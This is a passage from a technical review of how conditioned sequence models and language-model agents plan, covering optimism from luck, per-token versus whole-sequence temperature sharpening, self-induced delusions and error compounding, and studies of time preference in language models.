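where V(s′) is the value of the next state and E is the average over possible next states. The exponential lets one excellent outcome dominate the average. Suppose a gamble leads to a state worth 10 one time in a hundred and otherwise to a state worth 0, while a safe action leads to a state worth 3. The formula values the gamble at log(0.01 × e¹⁰ + 0.99), or about 5.4, so the planner gambles about eleven times in twelve. In the future it has inferred, the gamble pays off 99.6 percent of the time.

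Levine explains this as a hidden assumption that the agent can influence the environment's odds, at a penalty for departing from the true ones. His remedy is to hold the odds at their true values and let only the policy change. The planner then looks for the policy whose trajectories come closest to the inferred ones under those odds. This changes the value to

Q(s, a) = r + E[V(s′)],

which uses the ordinary average. The gamble is now worth 0.1 against 3, and the planner takes it about 5 percent of the time. It still gambles occasionally because the objective also rewards variety in its actions.

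With the odds fixed, conditioning alone is no longer enough. The planner has to work backwards from the end or improve its policy repeatedly. V now reflects the policy the planner will actually follow, so the repair also corrects its forecast of its own later choices. However, the method loses the simplicity that made conditioned sequence models attractive.

Another approach, in *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026), assigns probabilities to whole policies according to expected return, so it averages over luck before giving any policy more weight. *What type of inference is planning?* (2024) finds that ordinary conditioning makes optimal choices when actions have fixed results and the aim is to reach one of a set of states. It also shows that a fixed sequence of actions falls short when outcomes depend on chance, because it can't react to what happens. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning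 as Variational Inference* (2026) calls planning on good luck "optimistic inference" and still lists it as a known challenge for planners that condition on a goal.

### When the success criterion rewards luck

Russo blames the choice of success criterion. Exact conditioning never makes the event it conditions on less likely, so an agent can get a lower average return only because the operator conditioned on something else, such as a return of 100.

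He shows how to choose an event whose probability matches the average return. The developer scales all returns to lie between 0 and 1, then marks each record as a success with a probability equal to its scaled return. A record with a scaled return of 0.3 has a 30 percent chance of counting as a success. The overall success rate then equals the average scaled return, so the guarantee applies to the average return. In the jackpot example, the gamble succeeds 1 percent of the time and the safe action 10 percent. An agent trained on equal numbers of both actions and asked for success would choose the safe action ten times in eleven and average 9.2, compared with 5.5 for the recorded players and 1 for the agent asked for 100.

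Developers more often use a threshold and count every return above it as a success. Russo calls this a proxy and derives how its benefit compares with that of the faithful rule. At any history, let I be the action-influence under the faithful rule and Ĩ the action-influence under the proxy. The average advantage of the new actions, measured in true returns, changes by the factor

√(Ĩ/I) × correlation,

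where the correlation is between the two rules' ratings of the actions. A threshold can therefore help by separating good actions from mediocre ones more sharply. It does harm when the correlation turns negative, because the actions that most often clear the threshold are then worse on average.

Russo illustrates this with a choice among 100 arms that pay between 0 and 1. Ninety-nine of them pay 0.5 on average, but their payments tend to fall near 0 or 1. The other arm averages 0.9 and usually pays close to that. The player in the recorded data chooses arms at random. In a simplified version, the 99 volatile arms all have the same Beta(½, ½) distribution.

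| What counts as success | How often the agent pulls the special arm | Average payment |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded player, no conditioning | 1.0% | 0.504 |
| Faithful rule | 1.8% | 0.507 |
| Payment above 0.8 | 3.0% | 0.512 |
| Payment above 0.9 | 2.8% | 0.511 |
| Payment above 0.99 | 0.2% | 0.501 |

When the threshold is 0.8, the special arm clears it 92 percent of the time and a volatile arm about 30 percent, so success is strong evidence for the special arm. At 0.99, the special arm clears it only 1.5 percent of the time and a volatile arm about 6 percent, so the agent selects for volatility. The switch comes at about 0.97, and above that the agent does worse than the random player. Russo's version, where the volatile arms differ in shape, shows the same rise and fall.

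His account fits the jackpot example well, and it makes the agent's result in the gambling game look better. The agent gets the requested reward of 1 more often than the recorded players did (5/6 of the time instead of 1/2), and its average reward is higher (−0.17 instead of −2.17). Its result is poor only compared with the certain reward of 1 that was available.

A faithful criterion prevents luck from making the agent worse than its data, but luck can still leave the agent far from the best policy. In the example where no target fixes the problem, the reward is either 0 or 1, so asking for 1 is the same as asking for a high average. Conditioning raises the success rate from 2 percent to 50 percent, as the theorem guarantees, but that is still far below 99 percent. Without chance, the bad action would never have succeeded and the agent would never have copied it.

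### A test with random demand

Rawat tested these methods on a pricing problem in which a shop has 30 units of perishable stock and 20 periods to sell them. In each period the shop sets a price from 1 to 10, and the number of customers is random, with an average that depends on the price and on which of four demand conditions holds. Unsold units cost 2 each at the end. Every method learned from 500 recorded episodes, and Rawat compared their earnings with those of the best policy, computed by dynamic programming.

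| Method | Share of the best policy's earnings |
|---|---|
| RvS | 97.0% |
| Plain imitation | 96.8% |
| Decision Transformer | 96.3% |
| Conservative Q-Learning | 92.6% |

Random demand evidently does not always ruin a conditioned model. But the recorded prices were already close to the best ones, so plain imitation did almost as well as RvS, and conditioning could add little. Rawat writes that both conditioned methods beat imitation, but in his table the Decision Transformer does slightly worse. The requested return was also modest, close to what the best policy earns on average, so reaching it did not require unusually good luck.

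When Rawat made the recorded prices nearly random, RvS and the Decision Transformer fell to 86 percent of the best policy's earnings, while plain imitation stayed at 95 percent or more and Conservative Q-Learning at about 92. Rawat attributes the drop to the shortage of records that support the requested return. The bound of Brandfonbrener and colleagues becomes weak in this situation because a small α magnifies any luck in the successful records. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of luck from that of having too few good examples. Doing so would require a second run with the same average demand and no randomness.

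## Sharpening each choice separately

The agents above draw each action with the probability that the conditioned model gives it. Operators of language models usually adjust the probabilities before sampling by setting a temperature, T. The sampler raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = ½ the sampler squares the probabilities, so odds of 3 to 1 become 9 to 1. As T approaches 0, the probability of choosing the most likely option approaches 1.

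Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show in *The Well-Tempered Classifier* that lowering the temperature for a single choice makes the outcome less uncertain by nearly every reasonable measure, as users expect. But a text is a chain of choices, and the sampler sharpens each one separately. When actions have fixed results, acting step by step with exact sampling is equivalent to drawing whole successful trajectories. Sharpening each choice separately breaks this equivalence and also makes the early choices fit badly with the later ones.

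### A power of a sum and a sum of powers

Suppose a model writes two-letter texts. It writes ab with probability 0.44, and ba and bb with probability 0.28 each. An operator who wants to favour likely texts could square these probabilities and rescale them to sum to 1. The squares are 0.1936, 0.0784 and 0.0784, so the new probability of ab is about 0.55. This is also the probability that the first letter is a, because ab is the only text that starts with a.

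A sampler with a temperature of ½ squares the probabilities of the first letter instead. Those probabilities are 0.44 for a and 0.56 for b, and their squares are 0.1936 and 0.3136, so the sampler starts with a only 38 percent of the time. After a it always writes b, and after b it writes either letter half the time. The probability of the most likely text, ab, falls from 44 percent to 38 percent, even though each step favours the more likely option.

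Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, give the general formulas. Let x be a possible next token, y a possible continuation after it, and p(x, y) the probability of both given the text so far. Let ρ be the power, which equals 1/T. Before rescaling, the weight of x is

choice by choice: (Σ_y p(x, y))^ρ

whole sequences: Σ_y p(x, y)^ρ.

Sharpening each choice separately gives a power of a sum, because it adds the original probabilities of all the choice's continuations and then sharpens the total. Sharpening complete texts gives a sum of powers, because each text's probability is sharpened before adding. A choice with one likely continuation can then beat a choice with many unlikely ones, even if the unlikely ones originally had a higher total probability.

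An earlier paper, *Long Horizon Temperature Scaling* (Shih, Sadigh and Ermon, 2023), called the first method myopic. In its example, a language model chooses among "tap cabinet", "tap door" and "close door". Each has a probability of 0.3, and irrelevant answers make up the other 0.1. An operator lowers the temperature to get rid of the irrelevant answers. But two of the three actions start with "tap", so the sampler compares 0.6 for "tap" with 0.3 for "close". If it raises these probabilities to the fourth power and treats the irrelevant answers as one, "close door" drops to about 6 percent. Sharpening whole answers would leave each of the three actions at about a third.

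Sharpening each choice separately can make whole texts less predictable. In Mattei and Loureiro's example, the first token is one of two almost equally likely options. The slightly less likely one leads to a nearly certain second token, while the other leads to two almost equally likely second tokens. Raising the power from 2 to 10 makes the sampler pick the more likely first token more often, so the uncertainty of the whole text rises from about 1.52 to 1.55 bits, slightly more than with no sharpening.

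### The missing look-ahead

Ji, Tutunov and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Power Sampling*, proved that a single factor separates the two methods. The whole-sequence weight of x is

p(x)^ρ · ζ(x), where ζ(x) = Σ_y p(y | x)^ρ.

The first part is the weight that low-temperature sampling uses. The look-ahead factor ζ is the sum of the continuations' probabilities, each raised to the power ρ. In the two-letter example, ζ is 1 for a, which has one certain continuation, and 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5 for b. Multiplying b's weight of 0.3136 by 0.5 gives 0.1568, which brings the probability of starting with a back up to 0.55. At the last token, no continuations remain, so the two methods agree.

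The factor ζ is never more than 1, but it can be very small. With a power of 4, a choice with sixteen equally likely continuations has a ζ of 1/4096. Whole-sequence sharpening then favours a choice with one certain continuation, provided its next-token probability is more than one-eighth that of the first choice.

One can interpret ζ as the difference between a planner that ignores its own later sharpening and one that accounts for it, and the formula supports this interpretation. If the later steps kept their original probabilities, the probabilities of each choice's continuations would add up to 1, and ζ would drop out. So low-temperature sampling is the correct first step of a plan to sharpen only the present choice. But the sampler also sharpens the next choice, which departs from the plan even though nothing unexpected has happened.

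Ji and colleagues give an example of how sharpening each choice separately can lower accuracy. A model answering "what is 2 + 2" starts with a plan 40 percent of the time and with a guess 60 percent. Plans lead to the right answer 95 percent of the time and guesses 55 percent.

| Method, with a power of 4 | Starts with a plan | Right answer after a guess | Right answer overall |
|---|---|---|---|
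| Original probabilities | 40% | 55% | 71% |
| Sharpening each choice | 16% | 69% | 74% |
| Sharpening whole sequences | 55% | 69% | 86% |

Both sharpening methods treat the final answer the same way. They differ only in the first choice, where the choice-by-choice sampler moves towards guessing because it doesn't account for how much a plan narrows down what follows.

This is either a wrong forecast or a changing aim, depending on how one defines the aim. If the operator wants likely texts, as Shih and colleagues assume, the aim is fixed, and including ζ at every step removes the conflict. But one could also treat each step's rule as defining the aim at that step. In logarithms, the rule gives the present token ρ times the weight of each later token, and a later token gets the heavier weight when it becomes the present one. These are O'Donoghue and Rabin's present-biased weights, with β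 = 1/ρ. The fixed-aim reading fits better, because operators lower the temperature to improve the finished text and have no reason to care more about whichever token comes next.

### Sharpening a conditioned agent

A lower temperature can worsen the performance of an agent that underrates its later choices, because it amplifies whatever preference the conditioned model has, including one that comes from a wrong forecast. In the three-card game, the conditioned agent opens with a diamond one time in three and wins two-thirds of its games. Squaring the probabilities raises the odds against the diamond from 2:1 to 4:1, so the agent opens with a diamond a fifth of the time and wins 60 percent of its games. At a temperature of 0, it always opens with a heart and wins half.

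Sharpening whole successful sequences has the opposite effect here. The sequence of three diamonds makes up a third of the successes, and each of the four sequences that start with a heart makes up a sixth. Squaring these shares gives the diamond sequence as much weight as the four heart sequences together, so the agent opens with a diamond half the time and wins 75 percent of its games.

The improvement is partly luck, because whole-sequence sharpening would favour the diamond even if it were the worse card. It does so because the diamond's successes are concentrated in one sequence. This sharpening gives every step the same target, but that target favours probable sequences, which are not always good.

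### Sampling from the sharpened distribution

Calculating ζ exactly would require summing over every possible continuation, so researchers approximate it. Karan and Du's method, power sampling, writes a block of text at low temperature and then revises it. For each revision, it picks a random point in the draft, rewrites everything after it, and keeps or rejects the new version using a rule that compares the two versions' sharpened probabilities. With enough revisions, the drafts would follow the whole-sequence distribution. Karan and Du used ten revisions per block and estimate that this takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the text once.

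They tested the method with a power of 4 on competition mathematics (MATH500), programming tasks (HumanEval) and graduate-level science questions (GPQA). They compared it with the same model trained on mathematics problems using GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small open model.

| Method | MATH500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 49.6% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
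| Low temperature | 69.0% | 51.2% | 35.3% |
| Power sampling | 74.8% | 57.3% | 38.9% |
| GRPO | 78.5% | 53.7% | 39.9% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on two of the tests and beat it on the third, without training or checking the answers. But ordinary low-temperature sampling accounts for at least two-thirds of the improvement on each test. Looking ahead could account for the remaining improvement, which is about six points on MATH500 and HumanEval and under four on GPQA.

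Ji and colleagues estimate ζ directly. At each decision, their method takes the eight most likely candidates, generates eight trial continuations for each, and uses the continuations' probabilities to adjust the candidates' weights. It was up to ten times faster than Karan and Du's method and scored at least as well on these three tests. They also tried it on DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL, a model that reinforcement learning had already sharpened. On that model, lowering the temperature reduced the MATH500 score from 49.2 to 41.2 percent, while their method raised it slightly, to 50.2 percent.

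### Whether the target explains the gains

These improvements might come from allowing for later sharpening, or just from finding texts that the model gives a high probability. In October 2026, Talwar, Nemeth and Moss argued for the second explanation in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*. They found that the samplers don't reach their target distribution with realistic amounts of computation. Karan and Du's method behaves like hill climbing, rarely keeping a revision unless it is more probable than the version it replaces. In Ji and colleagues' method, the most probable trial continuation dominates each estimate of ζ.

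A third method, Power-SMC, develops many drafts in parallel and repeatedly copies the ones with the most weight. In a run with 64 drafts, the weights became so uneven within 64 tokens that the drafts were equivalent to only about eight equally weighted ones. By the end, there were only six distinct beginnings among the drafts.

Talwar and colleagues then tried simple selection. One version samples sixteen drafts at low temperature and, every 64 tokens, keeps the four most probable and copies them. They also built a more faithful sharpener, Power-RLOO, which trains the model itself to match the whole-sequence distribution. Training starts from low-temperature sampling, so the model only has to learn the look-ahead factor. The table shows MATH500 scores with a power of 4.

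| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Phi-3.5-mini-instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probabilities | 39.0% | 73.1% | 38.9% |
| Low temperature | 63.1% | 75.4% | 41.7% |
| Power-SMC | 70.6% | 76.9% | 46.6% |
| Selecting probable drafts | 70.0% | 76.9% | 45.6% |
| Power-RLOO | Training failed | 78.4% | 43.6% |

Selection recovers about 80 to 100 percent of Power-SMC's gain over low-temperature sampling. On GPQA, however, this version of selection did worse than low temperature with all three models. A different version, which picks the finished draft with the highest average log-probability per token, slightly beat Power-SMC there, so the best selection rule depends on the test.

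Power-RLOO helped Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct most, raising its GPQA score from 35.1 percent with low-temperature sampling to 41.0 percent. With Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, it barely changed the GPQA score and did worse than Power-SMC on MATH500. With the base model, it collapsed to very short answers.

That collapse follows from the target, because every further token can only lower a text's total probability. Suppose a model stops at some point with probability 0.05 and otherwise produces one particular token, followed by one of a thousand equally likely continuations. With a power of 4, low-temperature sampling stops there less than once in a hundred thousand times. Whole-sequence sharpening multiplies the weight of continuing by a ζ of one in a billion, so it stops more than 99.9 percent of the time. The less accurate samplers avoid the collapse only because they fail to match the target distribution.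 Talwar and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuned models are less prone to it because they have learned more in training about how long an answer should be.

There is also evidence that better sampling matters. In their *Reasoning with Sampling*, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) observe that revising from a random point rarely changes an early decision, such as which proof strategy to use. Their sampler instead revises from points where the model's uncertainty about the next token suddenly rises. With Qwen2.5-7B, this raised the MATH500 score from 67.4 to 71.9 percent. Using about the same number of tokens, their sampler also beat choosing the most probable of several complete drafts in all six comparisons with drafts written at the original temperature, and in five of six with low-temperature drafts.

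This weakens the case that selection is enough, but it doesn't show that matching the sharpened distribution is what helps. A sampler that revisits early decisions is also better at finding probable texts, which could explain the gain. Zhou and colleagues' comparison also left out the version of selection that copies promising drafts midway, which did best among the selection rules in two of Talwar and colleagues' three MATH500 tests.

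### More right answers, worse votes

Sharpening can also make a majority vote less accurate. In such a vote, an operator collects several drafts and takes the most common answer. Suppose two texts, each with a probability of 15 percent, give the right answer, and one text with a probability of 25 percent gives a wrong answer. The remaining 45 percent is spread evenly over 45 texts, each with a different wrong answer. The right answer is the most common, at 30 percent, and the leading wrong answer is at 25 percent. Squaring and renormalizing the texts' probabilities raises the right answer to 40 percent and the leading wrong answer to 56 percent. A single draft is now more likely to be right, but a vote over many drafts will almost certainly pick the wrong answer.

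Yang, Sun and Ma (2026), in *More Correct Mass, Worse Answers*, found this pattern in practice. They tested three models on programming, mathematics and physics problems, using a consensus of eight drafts for each problem. Applying the weights that a power of 4 requires lowered the score in seven of nine cases. In the worst case, a mathematics score fell from 34.1 to 15.7 percent. They also point out that the same power affects problems very differently. It hardly changes the weights when the drafts have similar probabilities, but it gives one draft nearly all the weight when the probabilities differ widely.

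The experiment reweighted eight ordinary drafts instead of drawing new ones from the sharpened distribution. With a power of 4, a draft that is e (about 2.7) times as probable as another gets about 20 times (e³) the other's weight. The vote can therefore come close to picking the most probable draft, so part of the loss may come from having only eight drafts to reweight.

Their remedy weights each draft by its rank among the eight instead of its raw probability, and the weight stops increasing near the top ranks. In the worst case, this brought the score back to 33.1 percent. It beat an unweighted vote in five of the nine cases, tied in one, and lost by at most one percentage point in the rest.

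## What the agent takes over from those it imitates

A demonstrator's actions often depend on things that aren't in the record, such as what she knew, how skilled she was and how much she disliked waiting. A sequence model can infer some of this from her moves, which helps it predict her next one. When the model acts in her place, it draws the same inferences from its own moves, but those inferences may be wrong. It can copy her impatience as well as her skill.

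### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Douglas and colleagues describe an expert trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall. She buys before a rise, sells before a fall and always makes a profit. The records include her trades and profits but not the information she acted on. If rises and falls are equally common, a model trained on these records buys and sells equally often and is right half the time. But it predicts a profit after every trade, because every recorded trade made one.

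Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, call this kind of error an auto-suggestive delusion. The expert's purchase is evidence that the stock will rise, because she buys only when she has seen a rise coming. The model makes the same prediction after its own purchase, because the two sequences look the same, even though its purchase was a guess and is no evidence about the stock. Conditioning on a profit doesn't help, since Q0 is 1 for both buying and selling, so their probabilities stay at one half each.

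Language models can treat their own guesses as facts. In another example from Douglas and colleagues, a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper guesses "Maxwell". People who write down an author's name usually know it, so the model continues as if Maxwell were the author.

A delusion can make an agent's later choice conflict with its earlier plan. Suppose a correct trade earns 10, a wrong one loses 10, and the trader can pay 2 straight after the trade to insure against the loss. Before the trade, the model assigns a 50 percent chance to a rise. A random trade would then average 3 with insurance (either 8 or −2) and 0 without it, so a planner using the model plans to insure. Once the planner has bought, the model assigns a 100 percent chance to a rise. Insurance now looks like a waste of 2, so the planner drops it, even though its goal hasn't changed and the only new event is its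 own guess.

This conflict arises only if the earlier self recognises that the trade will be a guess. A planner that trusted the model's forecasts from the start would expect a profit after either trade and would never plan to insure. Its plans would be consistent over time but based on the same mistake throughout, like those of the ferry program that underestimates how often the drawbridge is up.

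The remedy that Ortega and colleagues propose is to treat the agent's own actions as interventions, which means as choices imposed from outside the process that produced the records. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o what the agent observes afterwards. The two ways of updating are

as evidence: P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) · P(a | θ) · P(o | θ, a)

as an intervention: P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) · P(o | θ, a).

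The second formula leaves out P(a | θ), the probability that an expert who knew θ would have taken the action. The agent therefore learns from the effects of its action but not from having chosen it. After a random purchase, it still puts the chance of a rise at 50 percent until the price moves.

Ortega and colleagues illustrate the difference with a five-armed bandit. The best arm pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The demonstrator knows which arm is best and pulls it 60 percent of the time, and each of the others 10 percent. Suppose a model that doesn't know the best arm pulls arm 3 first and wins nothing. The probability that arm 3 is best should fall from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If the model counts its own pull as evidence, as if the demonstrator had made it, the probability instead rises to 33 percent and the model becomes more likely to pull arm 3 again.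 This happens because the demonstrator's choice of an arm is stronger evidence than a single loss.

They ran three simulations of twenty pulls with each formula. When the model treated its pulls as evidence, it settled on a wrong arm in two of the three runs, and in one of those it pulled the same bad arm nineteen times. When it treated them as interventions, it ended on the best arm every time. Three runs is a small sample, but the calculation above explains the pattern.

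To apply the intervention formula, one must know which hidden facts influenced the demonstrator, and training a network to predict the next item doesn't identify them. Ortega and colleagues suggest training in which the agent acts and an expert who knows the hidden fact then shows what she would have done. No number of recorded demonstrations can replace her. If the agent buys where the recorded expert sold, the record doesn't show what would have happened next, and records of her buying don't show it either, because they come from days when the stock was going to rise. The problem is small, however, when the observations soon reveal what the expert knew.

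### The padlock experiment

Douglas and colleagues tested whether retraining a model on its own attempts would remove a delusion. In their game, a padlock has fifteen two-way switches and opens when all of them match a secret code. The player flips one switch per turn. The first ten positions of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. The recorded experts know the whole code, so they never need more than fifteen flips.

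A model trained on these games can learn the first ten positions but can only guess the rest. It also learns that the lock opens once a player has flipped the last switches, so it is far too confident of success after its own guesses. The researchers measured this overconfidence as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the model's probabilities for the lock opening and the true ones. A model that was certain of an event with a true chance of one in four would score about 1.386.

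| Model | Delusion measure | Games in which the padlock opened |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Retrained on its own games | 0.177 | 17.1% |
| Trained only on random play | not given | 0.05% |

Retraining removed most of the delusion, because in the new records the lock stayed shut after wrong guesses. But the model opened the lock only slightly more often. A player who flips each of the five unknown switches once tries 6 of the 32 possible combinations, and so would open the lock 19 percent of the time. The model came close to that rate both before and after retraining, so it may have learned that its guesses usually fail without learning to keep trying. The expert games still helped, since the model trained only on random play almost never opened the lock.

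### Inferring one's own type

The hidden fact can also be who is acting. Suppose a model learns from the ledgers of many clerks. Half are careful and make mistakes in 2 percent of their entries, and the other half are careless and make mistakes in 30 percent. The model isn't told which kind of clerk to imitate, so it infers this from the entries so far, including its own.

| Entries so far | Probability of a careless clerk | Chance of a mistake in the next entry |
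|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 16% |
| One correct | 42% | 14% |
| One mistake | 94% | 28% |
| Ten correct | 3% | 3% |
| One mistake, then ten correct | 34% | 12% |

An early mistake makes later ones more likely. Even after ten correct entries in a row, the model is about four times as likely to make another mistake as it would be if it had made none.

Treating its own mistakes as signs of carelessness doesn't raise the model's average error rate if it imitates the clerks perfectly. Its ledgers then have the same distribution as theirs, so 16 percent of entries are wrong at every position in the ledger, though the mistakes cluster in some ledgers. The average does rise if the model also makes slips that the clerks would not have made, for instance because it is bad at arithmetic, since it treats these as signs of carelessness too. With an extra 5 percent chance of such a slip in each entry,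 the error rate is 20.2 percent in the first entry and 20.8 percent in the second, and it keeps rising.

A type can include an aim as well as a level of skill. Suppose half the recorded drivers were going to the harbour and half to a beach, and a model imitates them without being given a destination. If it happens to take a turn that mostly beach drivers took, it will probably drive on to the beach. A random choice has then determined the goal it pursues afterwards. Conditioning on catching the ferry prevents this, because the condition includes the destination at every step. It doesn't prevent predictor-policy incoherence, in which the model infers from an opening diamond that the player is probably a novice.

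### Errors that breed errors in language models

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models make more mistakes when they can see their own earlier ones. The researchers gave each model a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number. In every turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The researchers then replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. They marked a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one error did not make every later turn count as wrong.

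Accuracy at turn 100 fell steadily as the share of errors in the history rose. The researchers call this self-conditioning. Larger models handled the length of the history better, and models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell when the researchers added errors. The text was the same length in both cases, so length can't explain the fall.

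Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason in writing before answering did not show the effect, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Prompting a model to reason step by step did not remove it. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have made these models aim at a correct answer instead of a likely continuation, or that the models may attend less to past answers, which were never mentioned in their written reasoning. Showing a model only its most recent turns also helped, but telling it to check its earlier work was not enough. Since the training seems to matter more than the written reasoning, a newer model trained in the same way may not show the effect.

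The researchers also read annotated failures from three tests of language-model agents. They judged that roughly 20 percent of the failures on GAIA, 48 percent on ALFWorld and 33 percent on WebShop resembled self-conditioning. These figures are much weaker evidence than the controlled experiment, because an agent that repeats a mistake may be stuck for other reasons.

It is less clear that the models infer they are careless, as in the clerk example. Serval (*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, 2026) had Qwen3-8B, a small model that answered without written reasoning, fill in a ledger of up to 400 entries. Each line contained a running count of the entries, a code, a sum and a copied word. In one experiment, Serval changed the count in one of the model's past lines to 10 more than the true value. The model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. When a reminder of the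 true count came before every later message, the model returned to the correct count in all 20 runs, usually after one step.

A model that continues from a wrong count copies an old error but doesn't make a new one, since it still adds 1 each time. The clerk example makes a stronger prediction, that mistakes in the count will be followed by mistakes elsewhere. Serval's other results show little sign of this. When irrelevant text preceded each entry, the count was wrong on 5,072 of 8,000 lines, and these wrong counts stayed in the history. Yet the model got the code or the sum wrong in only 0.58 percent of the relevant entries, compared with 0.77 percent without the irrelevant text. The two rates were also close on a second computer, though the margin of error there doesn't rule out an increase of up to 62 percent. Also, a count that is always too high by the same amount may not look like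 careless work.

### Copying impatience

People who give extra weight to the present leave records of both their plans and their failures to carry them out. Suppose a model learns from the diaries of students preparing for an exam. On Sunday, all the students write that they will start studying on Monday. On Monday, 20 percent do, and 90 percent of those pass. The others put it off until the night before, and 45 percent of them pass. A model that imitates the diaries will also plan on Sunday to start on Monday, and then put it off 80 percent of the time.

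If an operator asks for a diary that ends in a pass, conditioning doubles the odds of starting on Monday, because early starters pass twice as often. The odds rise from 1:4 to 1:2, so the agent starts on Monday a third of the time and passes 60 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for the students. It would pass 90 percent of the time if it always started on Monday. The agent's aim of passing stays the same from Sunday to the exam, but it keeps the habit of starting late that it learned from people whose aims changed.

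How much of the delay the agent copies depends on how much delay affects the chance of reaching the goal. Exact conditioning would remove the delay completely if only early starters passed, and leave it unchanged if early and late starters passed equally often. The same applies to giving up halfway. *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent* (2026) uses a model in which a person with present bias abandons a series of tasks when the perceived cost of finishing exceeds β times the reward. An agent conditioned on a finished project would not copy the abandonment if its actions had fixed results. But it would still work when people who finish usually work, which may be just before the deadline.

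### What language models say about waiting

Most studies of time preference in language models ask them to choose between hypothetical rewards, so they measure stated answers. Erdem and Pobbathi Ashok (2025), in *Artificial Finance*, put questions from a survey of 53 countries to seven models, 100 times each. Two of the questions reveal present bias. One asks what amount X in a year would be as good as $100 now, and the other asks for the equivalent amount Y in ten years. If δ is the constant discount factor per year, then

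100 = β · δ · X and 100 = β · δ¹⁰ · Y.

Dividing one equation by the other gives δ, and β follows. The seven models' median answers were $105 and $259, which imply a β of about 1.05 and so no present bias. In the pooled table of countries and models, the medians were $200 and $1,000, which imply a β of about 0.60.

The models' answers look like interest calculations. At 10 percent a year, $100 grows to $259 in ten years, and at 5 percent it grows to $105 in one. Text about money contains many such calculations, so the models may have copied those instead of the way people feel about waiting. In that case, the answers reveal little about how a model would act if it had to wait.

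*Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues, 2026) also found that models were more patient than people. It used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between a smaller reward now and a larger one later. The answers are used to estimate each respondent's discount rate k, where a reward D days away counts for 1/(1 + kD) of its value. People have a k of about 0.013, so a reward 100 days away counts for 43 percent. The models' rates were three to eight times lower, so the same reward counts for between 70 and 86 percent. The formula fixes the shape of the discount curve and k measures only its steepness, so a low k doesn't show that a model's preferences would stay the same as the rewards came nearer.

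The answers were also unstable. Written reasoning made a 4-billion-parameter model more present-biased but an 8-billion-parameter model more patient. The researchers also offered the smaller model $20,000 in six months or a much larger sum in ten years. The deadline was one to five years away, so only the first option could meet it. The model chose the larger sum about half the time, depending mostly on the order of the options. Leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly 95 to 100 percent of the time. To guard against such effects, *EconEvals* (2025) repeats every question 20 times and swaps the order of the options in half of the repetitions.

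Instructions can change the answers too. *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues, 2025) found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek-Reasoner and grok-3-mini, chose later rewards when the prompt told them to be future-oriented. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (Bini, Cong and colleagues, 2026), which tested models for a broad set of human biases, found that larger and more advanced models gave more human-like answers to questions about preferences, but that asking models to decide rationally reduced the biases.

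### Behaviour over time

Two studies from the same group measured behaviour with a version of the marshmallow test. In each of about twenty simulated minutes, the model can either wait or eat a marshmallow, which earns 1 point and ends the game. If it waits until the end, it earns 2 points.

*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (Manakina, Bogdanov and Lung, 2026) reports on 19,200 games run with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The model ate at once in 12.5 percent of them and at some point in 24.1 percent. It could evidently imitate impatient people, but it did so mainly when the prompt described one. In any given minute, the odds of eating were 66 times as high for a model playing a child as for one playing an adult, and craving sweets also raised them. When the researchers removed both the ages and the cravings, nearly every game ended with the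 full reward.

Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, extended the test to eight models and 84,540 games. The models ate at once in 6.2 percent of games and at some point in about 17 percent (the paper reports 17.6 percent, but its counts give 16.6). Impulse or craving accounted for 43 percent of their stated reasons in the first few minutes of the game but only 16 percent in the last few, when tiredness or boredom accounted for 20 percent.

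Present bias could explain why a model eats at once, but not why it waits ten minutes and then eats. The marshmallow is always available immediately, while the larger reward keeps getting closer. A player who found waiting worthwhile at the start should therefore find it even more so later, whether or not she has present bias. A model that samples its actions will sometimes eat by chance, and a probability of less than 1 percent per minute would be enough to produce the later failures. References to tiredness in the models' output may come from how people write about waiting.

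A model trained on human behaviour also won't necessarily stick to its goals the way people do. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) compares people and models on a task in which they can keep working towards one goal or switch to another. Centaur, a language model trained on the results of psychology experiments, switched more often than the task required, and most of the models behaved differently from people.

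Neither marshmallow study asked the model for a plan at the start to compare with what it later did. Neither tested for the preference reversal that people show as a small early reward comes near. The results therefore show that language models can act out impatience, but not that they have the present bias of O'Donoghue and Rabin's planner.

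## Training an agent to foresee its own policy

A conditioned agent predicts its later choices from records of other agents, so one remedy is to train it on records of its own behavior. The developer runs the agent, records its actions and the outcome of each attempt, and trains the model on these records. The model now predicts how this agent would continue, and conditioning it on success again gives a new agent. Douglas and colleagues point out that much of the training that turns language models into assistants works this way. Russo cites STaR as an example, which fine-tunes a language model on its own written reasoning whenever that reasoning led to a correct answer.

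### Retraining in the card game

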